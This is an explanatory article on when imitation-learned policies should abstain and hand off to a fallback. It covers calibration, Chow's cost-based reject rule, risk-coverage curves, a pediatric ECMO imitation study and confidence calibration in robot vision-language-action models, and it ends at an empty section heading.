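# Abstention and safe fallbacks for imitation-learned policies with unreliable confidence

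## Imitation policies, their confidence, and the option not to act

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to perform a task from records of people doing it, such as clinicians adjusting a life-support machine, drivers steering a car or operators guiding a robot arm. Training produces an imitation policy, a rule that takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. Developers use imitation learning when experts can demonstrate a task more easily than anyone can program it, or when nobody may experiment on the real system, as in intensive care.

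By default, an imitation-learned policy returns an action for every situation it receives. A designer can add a check that compares a confidence score with a threshold and carries out the policy's action only if the score is high enough. Otherwise the system abstains, and a fallback replaces the proposed action. The check is meant to let the policy act only in situations its training prepared it for. This requires the score to be low in situations where the action would do harm, which imitation training alone does not ensure.

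### Behavior cloning

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the problem as supervised prediction. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The data are pairs (x, u), where x describes a situation and u is what the demonstrator did in it. The developer picks a family of functions with adjustable parameters and a loss that measures how far a predicted action is from the demonstrated one, then adjusts the parameters until the loss over the recorded pairs is small. The basic method needs no reward signal and no model of how the world responds to an action.

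An early example of an imitation policy is ALVINN, a driving system that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. Its network passed a 30-by-32-pixel camera image through five hidden units and chose among 30 steering outputs.

When the possible actions form a finite list, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave the demonstrated action. A policy trained with this loss returns a probability for every action. A neural network typically computes these probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each action's raw score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "increase", "same" and "decrease" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities estimate how likely the demonstrator would be to take each action in that situation.

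The three numbers always add up to one, and one of them is always the largest (ties aside), whether the situation resembles thousands of training cases or none. A policy that executes the most probable action therefore has no output that means "unfamiliar situation". Pomerleau already warned that a network trained only on accurate driving would perform poorly once it drifted from the center of the road, because its examples did not include recoveries. Errors can also compound, since one wrong action leads to situations that no demonstrator visited.

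In robot experiments, such a policy can repeat its usual movements even when the scene no longer fits the task. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents them as a prominent case of learning a direct mapping from sensor data to action. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) altered the scenes of LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of manipulation tasks on which these models succeed more than 90% of the time. In one task, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters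 barely changed the movement. Two of the three models tested, OpenVLA and pi0, never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position.

Newer models cope better with altered scenes. *ObjDream* (2026) reports 84.4% success on LIBERO-Plus, a related set of altered scenes, without further training on them, though a moved camera or a different starting pose of the robot still causes most of the trouble. The two benchmarks differ, so comparing their figures does not measure progress directly. Acting on an absent object, a failure seen in the 2025 models, also still occurs. *FocusVLA* (2026) shows a robot that drops its object, does not try to pick it up again, and goes through the motion of placing it at the target.

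Choosing among several candidate actions does not remove the problem. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) lists four robot methods that generate a number of candidates, score each one and execute the one with the best score. None of these methods can reject every candidate, so the robot acts even when all of them are bad.

### Acting only above a threshold

The rule compares c(x), the confidence score in situation x, with a threshold τ. The system executes the policy's action if c(x) ≥ τ and uses the fallback otherwise. The score is often the largest action probability, 0.67 in the example above, but it can be any number the system computes before acting. Osa and colleagues describe a 2009 method by Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso that uses a rule of this form. When the score falls below the threshold, the learner asks the demonstrator to show it what to do.

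Fallbacks differ in what they require. A no-op leaves every control as it is and needs nothing else. A system can also switch to a simpler policy or move to a safe state, such as a car stopped at the roadside, if one exists. Deferral hands the decision to a person, who must be available in time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network, which should pass control to doctors when its confidence is low. None of these fallbacks is inherently harmless, and even a no-op that leaves an oxygen setting unchanged can injure a patient whose blood oxygen is falling.

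Two quantities describe how the rule performs, and both come from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Let g(x) equal 1 when the system acts and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of g over all situations, or the share of decisions on which the policy acts. Selective risk is the average loss among those decisions alone, which *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) writes as

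selective risk = E[loss × g(X)] / E[g(X)].

If the loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, this is the error rate among executed actions. A designer concerned about injury can count harm instead of error. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes the quantity as the risk of a "silent" failure, an error in a case the system has accepted.

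*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) explains that a higher threshold lowers coverage and can lower selective risk. Selective risk falls only if errors are more common at low scores than at high ones. It excludes whatever happens in cases below the threshold, so a system that acts on one easy decision in a thousand may have a selective risk near zero while the fallback does harm in many of the other 999.

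### Calibration

A designer choosing a threshold in advance wants a score with a definite meaning. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct predictions. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Formally, the probability of being correct, given a confidence of p, equals p for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite set of cases can test this at every value of p, so researchers sort the cases into bins by confidence. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives 15 as the usual number of bins. For each bin m they compute the average confidence, conf(m), and the share of right predictions, acc(m). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

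ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a policy chooses among ten actions and has made 1,000 decisions, sorted into three bins of equal width.

| Confidence bin | Decisions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.55 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
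| 2/3 to 1 | 600 | 0.90 | 480 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.010 + 0.015 + 0.060 = 0.085. Because the formula takes absolute values, the underconfident lowest bin raises the total just as the overconfident top bin does. Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, the largest single gap (0.10 here), for uses in which the worst case matters more than the average.

Now suppose the system acts only when confidence exceeds 2/3. Coverage is then 60%, and 120 of the 600 executed actions are wrong. This selective risk of 20% is lower than the 33% it would have been if the policy had acted every time, but an operator who relied on the average confidence of 0.90 would have expected only 60 errors.

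How well confidence scores are calibrated varies by model. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a small network of an older design but much more overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later showed that some newer families of image classifiers are both accurate and well calibrated, so large networks are not necessarily overconfident. There is less evidence for robot policies. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) called the question of whether such models are calibrated "largely unaddressed" and began to measure their calibration.

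### An example from pediatric intensive care

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) supports patients whose heart or lungs have failed. A circuit outside the body draws the patient's blood, adds oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and returns it. Staff watch the patient and adjust the treatment for days. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) trained imitation policies on records of ECMO treatment at the Children's Medical Center in Dallas.

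The data cover 78 children, with an average age of 4.66 years and an average record of 215 hours. They exclude children with congenital heart disease, whose care is more complex. The records total nearly 17,000 hours, but successive hours of one child's treatment are similar, so the effective sample size for judging how well a policy carries over to a new patient is closer to 78. The description of each hour contains 48 values: 23 clinical variables, the change in each since the previous hour, the type of ECMO, and whether the child was on the circuit.

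The policy predicts an action for each of four "knobs": the pressures of oxygen and carbon dioxide in arterial blood (PO₂ and PCO₂), the oxygen saturation of the blood (SpO₂), and the oxygen concentration of the supplied gas (FiO₂). The clinicians' actions are not in the records, so the researchers inferred them from hourly changes in each variable. They labeled the action "increase" if the variable rose from one hour to the next by more than a threshold set by physicians, "decrease" if it fell by more than the threshold, and "same" otherwise. The thresholds are 25 mmHg for PO₂, 5 mmHg for PCO₂, 5% for SpO₂ and 10% for FiO₂.

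The actions inferred from the demonstrations are less certain than they look, because three of the four knobs are measurements of the patient, which also change with the illness. In *A Preliminary Approach for Learning Relational Policies*, an earlier ECMO study that inferred actions in a similar way, Skinner, Raman and colleagues (2020) conceded that they could not tell the effects of treatment from the course of the disease. Even "same" is ambiguous, because when a clinician works hard to hold a falling value steady, the record shows no change.

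Four knobs with three options each allow 81 combined actions. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues avoid learning the combinations by training a separate predictor for each knob, and each predictor works in two stages:

1. A first classifier estimates the probability that the knob will change in the coming hour. If this probability does not pass a cutoff, which the researchers tuned on the training data, the output is "same".
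2. If it does pass, a second classifier, trained only on hours in which a change occurred, picks "increase" or "decrease".

This design was meant to deal with imbalanced data, since clinicians leave most knobs alone in most hours. It only loosely resembles a confidence threshold with a no-op as fallback, because the cutoff applies to the probability of any change, and the paper describes no threshold for doubt about the direction. Suppose the cutoff is 0.40, the probability of a change is 0.45, and the second classifier favors "increase" by 51 to 49. The output is "increase", although the predicted probability is 0.23 for "increase" and 0.55 for "same".

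The researchers compared three kinds of classifier within this design. TabPFN is a transformer network that its developers trained in advance on many synthetic tables; it takes the labeled examples along with the new case and returns probabilities without further training. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, 200 of them here. The third was a neural network with three layers. The researchers tested each classifier on one child after training it on all the others, and repeated this for every child. Plain accuracy would have made the results look better than they were, because if 90% of hours are "same", a program that always answers "same" is right 90% of the time. They therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the separate classes and would be one third for that program, and macro-F1, which also penalizes false alarms.

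TabPFN had the highest balanced accuracy on all four knobs and the best macro-F1 on most of them. Its ECE was also substantially lower than that of XGBoost and the neural network, so Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues conclude that it provides "reliable confidence estimates". This is a fair reading of the comparison, but ECE is limited evidence of reliability because it weights each bin by its size. Hours without a change make up most of the data, so ECE can be low even when calibration is poor in the few hours when a change was in question. Every test patient also came from the same hospital as the training patients.

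The study measured how well a policy predicts what clinicians do. It did not test whether withholding doubtful recommendations prevents harm, or whether children would fare better or worse under the policy's choices. The researchers propose future work to check whether departures from the clinicians' actions are associated with neurological injury.

At the bedside, the output "same" from such a predictor can mean two things. With the cutoff of 0.40, the predictor outputs "same" both for an hour with a 0.02 probability of change and for one with a 0.38 probability. The first "same" is a confident prediction that the clinicians would leave the knob alone. The second is a default, given because the probability fell short of the cutoff. If the probabilities are calibrated, clinicians made a change in 38 of 100 such hours. A clinician who sees only the word can't tell the two cases apart. Nor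 can anyone compute coverage from the outputs, because the first "same" counts as acting and the second as abstaining. Displaying the probability or adding a separate "no recommendation" output would distinguish these cases, but neither would reveal a third, in which the child's condition is unlike anything in the records and the first classifier still returns 0.02.

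## Choosing when to act: thresholds from the costs of error and of inaction

The ECMO predictors use cutoffs tuned on past records. A designer can instead derive a threshold from estimates of the harm a wrong action does and the harm the fallback does. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) describes the best rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. The same reasoning applies to a policy that can decline to act.

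### Chow's rule for actions

Let c be the probability that the policy's proposed action is acceptable, W the loss from executing an unacceptable action, and F(s) the expected loss from the fallback in state s. W and F(s) are both measured relative to an acceptable action, which has zero loss.

Acting has an expected loss of (1 − c) × W, and abstaining has an expected loss of F(s). Acting is therefore at least as good as abstaining when

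(1 − c) × W ≤ F(s), which rearranges to c ≥ 1 − F(s)/W.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so the designer can state them in any common unit. Suppose a wrong change to a child's oxygen supply has a loss of 20. In a stable patient, leaving the setting alone for another hour has a loss of 1, and the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. In an unstable patient, the same inaction has a loss of 4, and the threshold falls to 0.80. If the loss from inaction, F, equals or exceeds the loss from a wrong action, W, the threshold is zero or negative. The system should then never abstain, because even an action certain to be wrong would do no more harm than the fallback. When a policy executes the most probable of three actions, that action always has a probability of at least one third, so the policy never abstains once F reaches two thirds of W.

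The basic form of the rule assigns the same loss to every rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets this loss vary by case, as F(s) does here. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) also allows different errors to have different losses. The system then computes the expected loss of its action over everything that might be true, and abstains if it exceeds the loss from the fallback.

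Which error is likely can change the decision even when confidence stays the same. Suppose a policy proposes "increase" with a probability of 0.96, and the loss from abstaining, F, is 1. The loss from increasing is 5 if "same" was right and 100 if "decrease" was right. If the remaining 0.04 is all on "same", the expected loss from increasing is 0.2, so the system should act. If it is all on "decrease", the expected loss is 4, so the system should abstain.

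When the fallback is a no-op, its harm often depends on whether the action was needed. Suppose inaction causes a loss of M if the proposed change was right and no loss otherwise. Then F(s) = c × M, and the rule becomes c ≥ W / (W + M). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent result for yes-or-no decisions, in which the best threshold for a calibrated model is the loss from acting divided by the loss from a missed case.

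Thresholds of this kind can be low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Advanced surgery is usually recommended when the probability is at least 10%. This threshold treats the benefit of advanced surgery on a malignant tumor as nine times the harm of unnecessary advanced surgery on a benign one (M = 9W). Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to ratios from 19 to 1.5. Experts in one specialty thus disagreed about this ratio by a factor of more than ten, and an ECMO team that tried to put numbers on W and F should expect similar disagreement.

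### Why one fixed threshold fails

If the proposed actions for the stable and the unstable patient each have a 0.90 probability of being acceptable, acting has an expected loss of 2 for both. The system should abstain for the stable patient, where the fallback has a loss of 1, and act for the unstable one, where the fallback has a loss of 4. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would make it wrongly abstain for the unstable patient, and one of 0.80 would make it wrongly act for the stable patient. A compromise of 0.88 leads to both kinds of mistake. The system would act for a stable patient at 0.90 and abstain for an unstable patient at 0.85, even though acting for the unstable patient would have an expected loss of 3, compared with 4 for the fallback.

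W also varies, because some wrong actions do more damage than others. If F is 1, a wrong increase has a loss of 5 and a wrong decrease has a loss of 50, then "increase" needs a probability of 0.80 and "decrease" needs 0.98. *MOBA* (2019) uses two rejection thresholds in this way for two-class problems with unequal losses. A multi-knob policy needs a threshold for each direction of each knob, and each threshold should change with the patient's condition.

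*Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and considers a system badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change. It also repeats a 2016 finding by Corinna Cortes and colleagues that, if the policy comes from a restricted family of functions, the best region for abstaining generally can't be defined by a threshold on the policy's own confidence. A policy too simple to capture what the demonstrators did may give the same confidence score to situations it handles well and situations it handles badly. No threshold can separate them, so the system needs another function to decide when to abstain.

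Where the score does approximate c, its errors change the decision only when they move a case across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

Some designers avoid estimating F, the cost of abstaining. Franc and colleagues note that this cost is hard to state when its units differ from those of an error's cost, as when a deferral takes up a nurse's time and a wrong action injures a patient. Designers can instead set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same type of rule as Chow's, a cutoff on the action's expected loss. However, the cutoff is the same for every case. Under a target such as "at most 5% errors",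 abstaining on an unstable patient counts as no worse than abstaining on a stable one.

### Thresholds tuned for a predictive score

Developers often choose the threshold that maximizes a measure of predictive performance on past data. Each measure carries an assumption about losses, whether or not the developer intended it. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy is the right measure only if the two kinds of error are equally bad. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

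Maximizing F1, a popular metric when one class is rare, involves a stranger assumption, that the threshold for acting should never exceed 0.5, however much harm a wrong action does. For a detector that flags the hours in which a change is due, F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flags plus the number of actual changes. Flagging one more hour, with probability p of a change, adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best achievable F1, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 0.5.

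The threshold also depends on the other cases in the data. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the detector flags a case with a probability of 0.1 if that is the highest in its batch, but not if most of the batch is at 0.5, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3. A detector with no information maximizes F1 by flagging everything. A clinical policy that did this would recommend a change every hour because its model can't distinguish between the hours.

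The table compares thresholds for a calibrated detector when a change is due in 10% of hours. The losses and the best F1 of 0.40 are invented.

| Basis of the threshold | Threshold | Assumption about losses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | A needless change and a missed one are equally bad |
| F1, with a best value of 0.40 | 0.20 | Depends on the detector and the other cases |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.10 | A missed change is nine times as bad |
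| Stated losses, W = 20 and M = 5 | 0.80 | A needless change is four times as bad |

Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximizing the Youden index, which is balanced accuracy on a different scale, implicitly sets the threshold at the share of positive cases. The figure for balanced accuracy follows from this. They advise choosing the threshold on medical grounds instead. A good predictive score does not make up for a badly chosen threshold. With the losses in the last row, a detector tuned for balanced accuracy would recommend a change at a probability of 0.15, where the expected loss is 17 from acting and 0.75 from leaving the knob alone.

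### The risk-coverage curve

A designer who has no agreed losses can still examine how errors fall as the system abstains more often. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes tracing it by ranking the test predictions by confidence, computing the error rate in the most confident fraction, and repeating with larger fractions until every prediction is included. With a useful score, the curve starts low and rises toward the overall error rate at full coverage. If the system abstains at random, the curve is flat at the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this flat line as its baseline.

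The 1,000 decisions in the earlier calibration example give three points on such a curve, at coverages of 60%, 90% and 100%. The average loss per decision depends on the fallback as well:

average loss = W × (share of all decisions executed and wrong) + F × (1 − coverage).

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* calls the share in the first term the generalized risk. The table compares three values of F, with W set at 20.

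| System acts on | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk | Loss if F = 1 | Loss if F = 8 | Loss if F = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | undefined | 0% | **1.0** | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| Top bin | 60% | 20% | 12% | 2.8 | **5.6** | 8.4 |
| Top two bins | 90% | 30% | 27% | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Everything | 100% | 33% | 33% | 6.6 | 6.6 | **6.6** |

The curve is the same in all three cases, but depending on F, it is best to act on nothing, on the top bin or on everything. Chow showed how to read this choice from a closely related curve of errors against rejections. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of that curve at each point equals the rejection threshold. In the example, going from 0% to 60% coverage adds 12 errors over 60 extra actions, a slope of 0.20. The next two steps have slopes of 0.50 and 0.60. Extending coverage is worthwhile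 as long as the slope is below F/W, which is 0.05, 0.40 and 0.75 for the three fallbacks.

The risk-coverage curve is therefore good for comparing two confidence scores on the same policy, and for checking whether a target error rate is achievable at a coverage staff would find useful. It can't determine the threshold without an estimate of F, because selective risk excludes the abstained cases. A single curve also pools stable and unstable patients, who need different thresholds. At low coverage, the error rate is calculated from only a few cases, so seeing no errors at 2% coverage is weak evidence of a low error rate.

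Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, where smaller is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* argues that this gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence, and proposes the area under the curve of generalized risk instead. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores, switching measures changed the ranking on five of six data sets. The Pap smear study describes another problem, which comes from pooling results across models. A separately calibrated model scored each of its five test sets, so a pooled curve mixed confidence values from different scales, and its area could differ appreciably from the average of the five separate areas. A pooled curve for the ECMO predictors could have the same problem, because each test patient had a separate model.

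### Abstaining where good policies disagree

Chow's rule needs a reliable confidence score c for each case. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need one. It uses records of patients' outcomes after treatment to find policies that perform almost equally well, and abstains where two of them recommend different treatments.

Each record contains a description of a patient, which of two treatments the patient received, and an outcome between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The developer chooses a family of candidate policies, such as all decision trees up to three levels deep. Nobody observes what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, so the method weights each outcome by the inverse of the probability of the treatment received. If one in four similar patients received treatment A, each of their outcomes counts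 four times. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the records into two halves.
2. On the first half, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value, meaning the best average outcome.
3. It keeps every policy whose estimated value is close enough to the best that the data cannot clearly separate them. The margin shrinks as the number of records grows and widens for policies that disagree more with the best one.
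4. It turns each of these policies into an abstaining version, which gives the treatment when the policy agrees with the best one and abstains when it does not.
5. On the second half, it selects the abstaining version with the highest estimated value.

Suppose the best tree gives a drug when lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply, exceeds 2, and an almost equally good tree gives it above 4. If step 5 selects the version built from the second tree, the final policy treats patients above 4, withholds the drug below 2, and abstains in between. It abstains only where these two trees disagree, even if other near-optimal trees disagree with the best one elsewhere.

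Step 5 needs a value for abstaining. Sawarni and colleagues set it to the average of the outcomes under the two treatments, which is the expected result of choosing between them by coin flip, plus a fixed bonus p. The better treatment exceeds that average by half the difference between the treatments, so abstaining has a higher value than either treatment when they differ by less than 2p. If the outcome is survival and p is 0.05, abstaining has the higher value when survival rates differ by less than 10 percentage points.

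The bonus p takes the place of the fallback loss in Chow's rule, but its value is assumed. It is the same for every patient, and the records don't establish that a clinician given the deferred case would outperform a coin flip by that amount. Sawarni and colleagues also offer another interpretation of p. If abstaining means choosing a treatment at random, maximizing the value with bonus p is equivalent to optimizing for the worst case in which outcomes have shifted by up to 2p since the data were collected. This gives a designer a reason to choose a particular p, but it doesn't measure how well the fallback performs.

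The main theorem limits the regret, the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best policy in the family. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ constant × [d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)] / (p n κ²).

Here n is the number of records, d measures the complexity of the policy family, and κ is the smallest probability any patient had of receiving either treatment. Apart from the logarithm, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many records reduce it about tenfold. Ordinary policy learning generally achieves only 1/√n, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many records. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it gives the bonus to the abstaining policy but not to the policy it is measured against. As p approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. If the system flips a coin whenever the policy abstains and receives no bonus, the guaranteed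 rate is again only 1/√n.

The theorem rests on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy in intensive care. The first, no hidden confounding, requires that among patients with the same recorded description, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared under each option. It fails if clinicians treat a child more aggressively because of something they see at the bedside but do not record. The second, overlap, requires that every kind of patient had a real chance of receiving either treatment. If clinicians always raise the oxygen when saturation falls below a certain level, the records contain no evidence about leaving it unchanged in those cases. Near-violations of overlap also weaken the guarantee, since lowering κ from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by 25.

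The basic algorithm also needs the treatment probabilities, which are known in a randomized trial but not from hospital records. When they are unknown, Sawarni and colleagues estimate both the probabilities and the outcomes, and the fast rate still holds if both estimates improve quickly enough with more data. The method covers a single choice between two treatments, not a series of hourly adjustments.

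A variant replaces the assumed bonus with a test. When the policy abstains, the variant uses the recommendation of an existing baseline policy. It estimates on held-out records how much this combination improves on the baseline alone, and adopts the combination only if the lower confidence limit of the improvement is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the variant kept its false-approval rate at or below the intended 5%. A simpler method without abstention did better with 500 records or fewer, and the variant did better with 1,000 or more. All of these experiments used synthetic data.

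Pure imitation cannot use this method, because its records contain no outcomes. The ECMO group has since added outcomes to its data. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues again studied 78 children, this time with four settings that clinicians control directly. Physicians specified a reward that combines hourly stability with neurological injury. The new method sorts the hours into 100 clusters of similar states and counts how often clinicians took each action in each cluster. The policy can favor an action for its reward only if that count reaches a minimum N. Otherwise, it keeps the clinicians' own frequencies. This form of abstention depends on the amount of data instead of a confidence score.

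| Policy | Estimated value (higher is better) | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no minimum count | −0.18 | 68% |
| Minimum count N = 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Minimum count N = 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% |

The values come from a model fitted to past records, and the researchers caution that neither these values nor agreement with clinicians establishes that a policy is beneficial or safe. They compared the settings of N using a score that weights estimated value and agreement equally. N = 5 scored 0.65, narrowly ahead of 10 and 15, which both scored 0.63. Choosing N this way is open to the same objection as tuning for F1, since the score doesn't include how a wrong or missed adjustment affects a child. The count is also weaker evidence than it appears, because five hours in one cluster can all come from the same patient.

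## What an imitation policy's confidence measures

In Chow's rule, c is the probability that the proposed action is acceptable. Behavior cloning instead trains a policy to estimate the probability that the demonstrator would take that action. Other confidence scores estimate whether the whole task will succeed, or how closely the situation resembles the training data. A score can be accurate for one of these quantities and badly wrong for another.

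### Four quantities

| Quantity | Question | Records needed to check a score against it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator match | Would the demonstrator take this action here? | Demonstrations kept out of training |
| Acceptability | Is this action good enough here? | Expert judgments of single actions, or evidence of their effects |
| Task success | Will the whole attempt reach its goal? | Completed attempts, labeled as successes or failures |
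| Familiarity | Does this situation resemble the training data? | The training situations |

Suppose 10 mg and 12 mg of a drug are equally good for some patients. Clinicians give each dose in 48% of these cases and something else in 4%. A perfectly trained policy therefore assigns each dose a probability of 0.48. If the policy abstains whenever its highest probability is below 0.80, it abstains for all of these patients, although either dose would be fine. Recalibrating on more demonstrations would change nothing, because the policy's confidence already matches the probability that a clinician would choose the same dose.

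A habitual error has the opposite effect and makes the policy more confident. Suppose clinicians at one hospital leave the oxygen supply unchanged in 97 of 100 hours in which a certain kind of patient needs less. The policy learns to output "same" with a confidence of 0.97, which passes a threshold of 0.95. More records from the same hospital make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The ECE stays near zero because it compares the policy's confidence with the choices of the clinicians who made the mistake. The ECE values in the ECMO study have the same limitation.

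Task success and acceptability also differ. A robot that has broken a glass can no longer succeed at serving a drink, but stopping is still acceptable. Familiarity is even less closely related to either, since some common situations are difficult and some new ones are harmless.

### The probability of the chosen action

The action probability is the easiest confidence score to obtain, because the policy already computes it. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Thomas Zollo and Richard Zemel tested whether it can be used as an estimate of the probability of task success. One of the models they tested, OpenVLA, describes each movement with seven numbers, six for the motion of the arm and one for the gripper. For each number, it assigns a probability to every value on a fixed list and executes the most probable one. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the seven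 chosen values to get the confidence score, and built similar averages for three other models, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA.

The researchers ran the models on four suites of LIBERO tasks and added versions of OpenVLA with lower-precision parameters, for 22 combinations of model and suite. Each combination had 500 simulated trials, with 50 starting arrangements for each of ten tasks. They recorded the score before the robot moved and compared it with the share of trials that succeeded.

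The table gives five of the 22 results. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The last column, calculated from the success rates, is the Brier score that results from using the suite's overall success rate as the confidence for every trial.

| Model and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
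|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| NORA, Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on suites where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend. UniVLA's calibration error on the Spatial suite was mostly underconfidence. Only 2.8% of its trials failed, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of its ECE of 0.162.

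In all 22 combinations, the constant forecast would have had a lower Brier score than the policy's confidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the constant forecast uses a success rate that nobody knows in advance, and part of the policies' error came from a wrong average confidence that recalibration could correct. But when Zollo and Zemel replaced each trial's confidence with the average for its combination, the Brier score generally changed little. This suggests that differences between trials in confidence before the robot moves do little to predict which trials will fail.

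Calibration also depends on how the seven probabilities are combined. Averaging them gave the lowest ECE across the four models, at 0.137, compared with 0.270 for taking the lowest probability. But the lowest probability worked best for MolmoAct, and the highest worked best for UniVLA, where it gave an ECE of 0.049 compared with 0.123 for the average. A designer who adopts a new policy therefore can't assume that the old formula still suits it.

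### Confidence during an attempt

Zollo and Zemel also measured calibration at 100 points between the start and end of each attempt, for OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites. In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about the midpoint, then leveled off or worsened. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed attempts tended to be widest near the midpoint. UniVLA showed a similar rise and decline.

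The early improvement is plausible because the robot has seen more of the scene by then. The late decline comes from using an action probability to estimate task success. Once a failure is irreversible, the probability of success is zero, but the policy can still assign high probability to its next action. Its confidence could therefore stay above a monitor's fixed threshold after the robot has failed.

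Averaging all the confidence scores since the start of an attempt lowered the Brier score but usually raised the ECE. Near the end of an attempt, even the group with the lowest averages had high confidence, although almost none of those attempts succeeded. The averages separated failures from successes better than single scores did, but a designer could not read them as probabilities of success.

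The researchers used a robot that puts a wine bottle on a rack to illustrate how a monitor might use the midpoint pattern. Their rule stops the robot only if confidence is in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task and the gripper is near or touching an object. In one attempt, confidence dropped before the robot touched the bottle, which it later knocked over. Another attempt began with low confidence, recovered and succeeded. In a third, confidence fell below the threshold during the grasp, but the attempt succeeded. These examples don't establish how often the rule would be right. The rule also needs a way to estimate progress, because the researchers calculated each stage from the final length of the attempt, which isn't available while the robot is working.

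### Two corrections to the action probability

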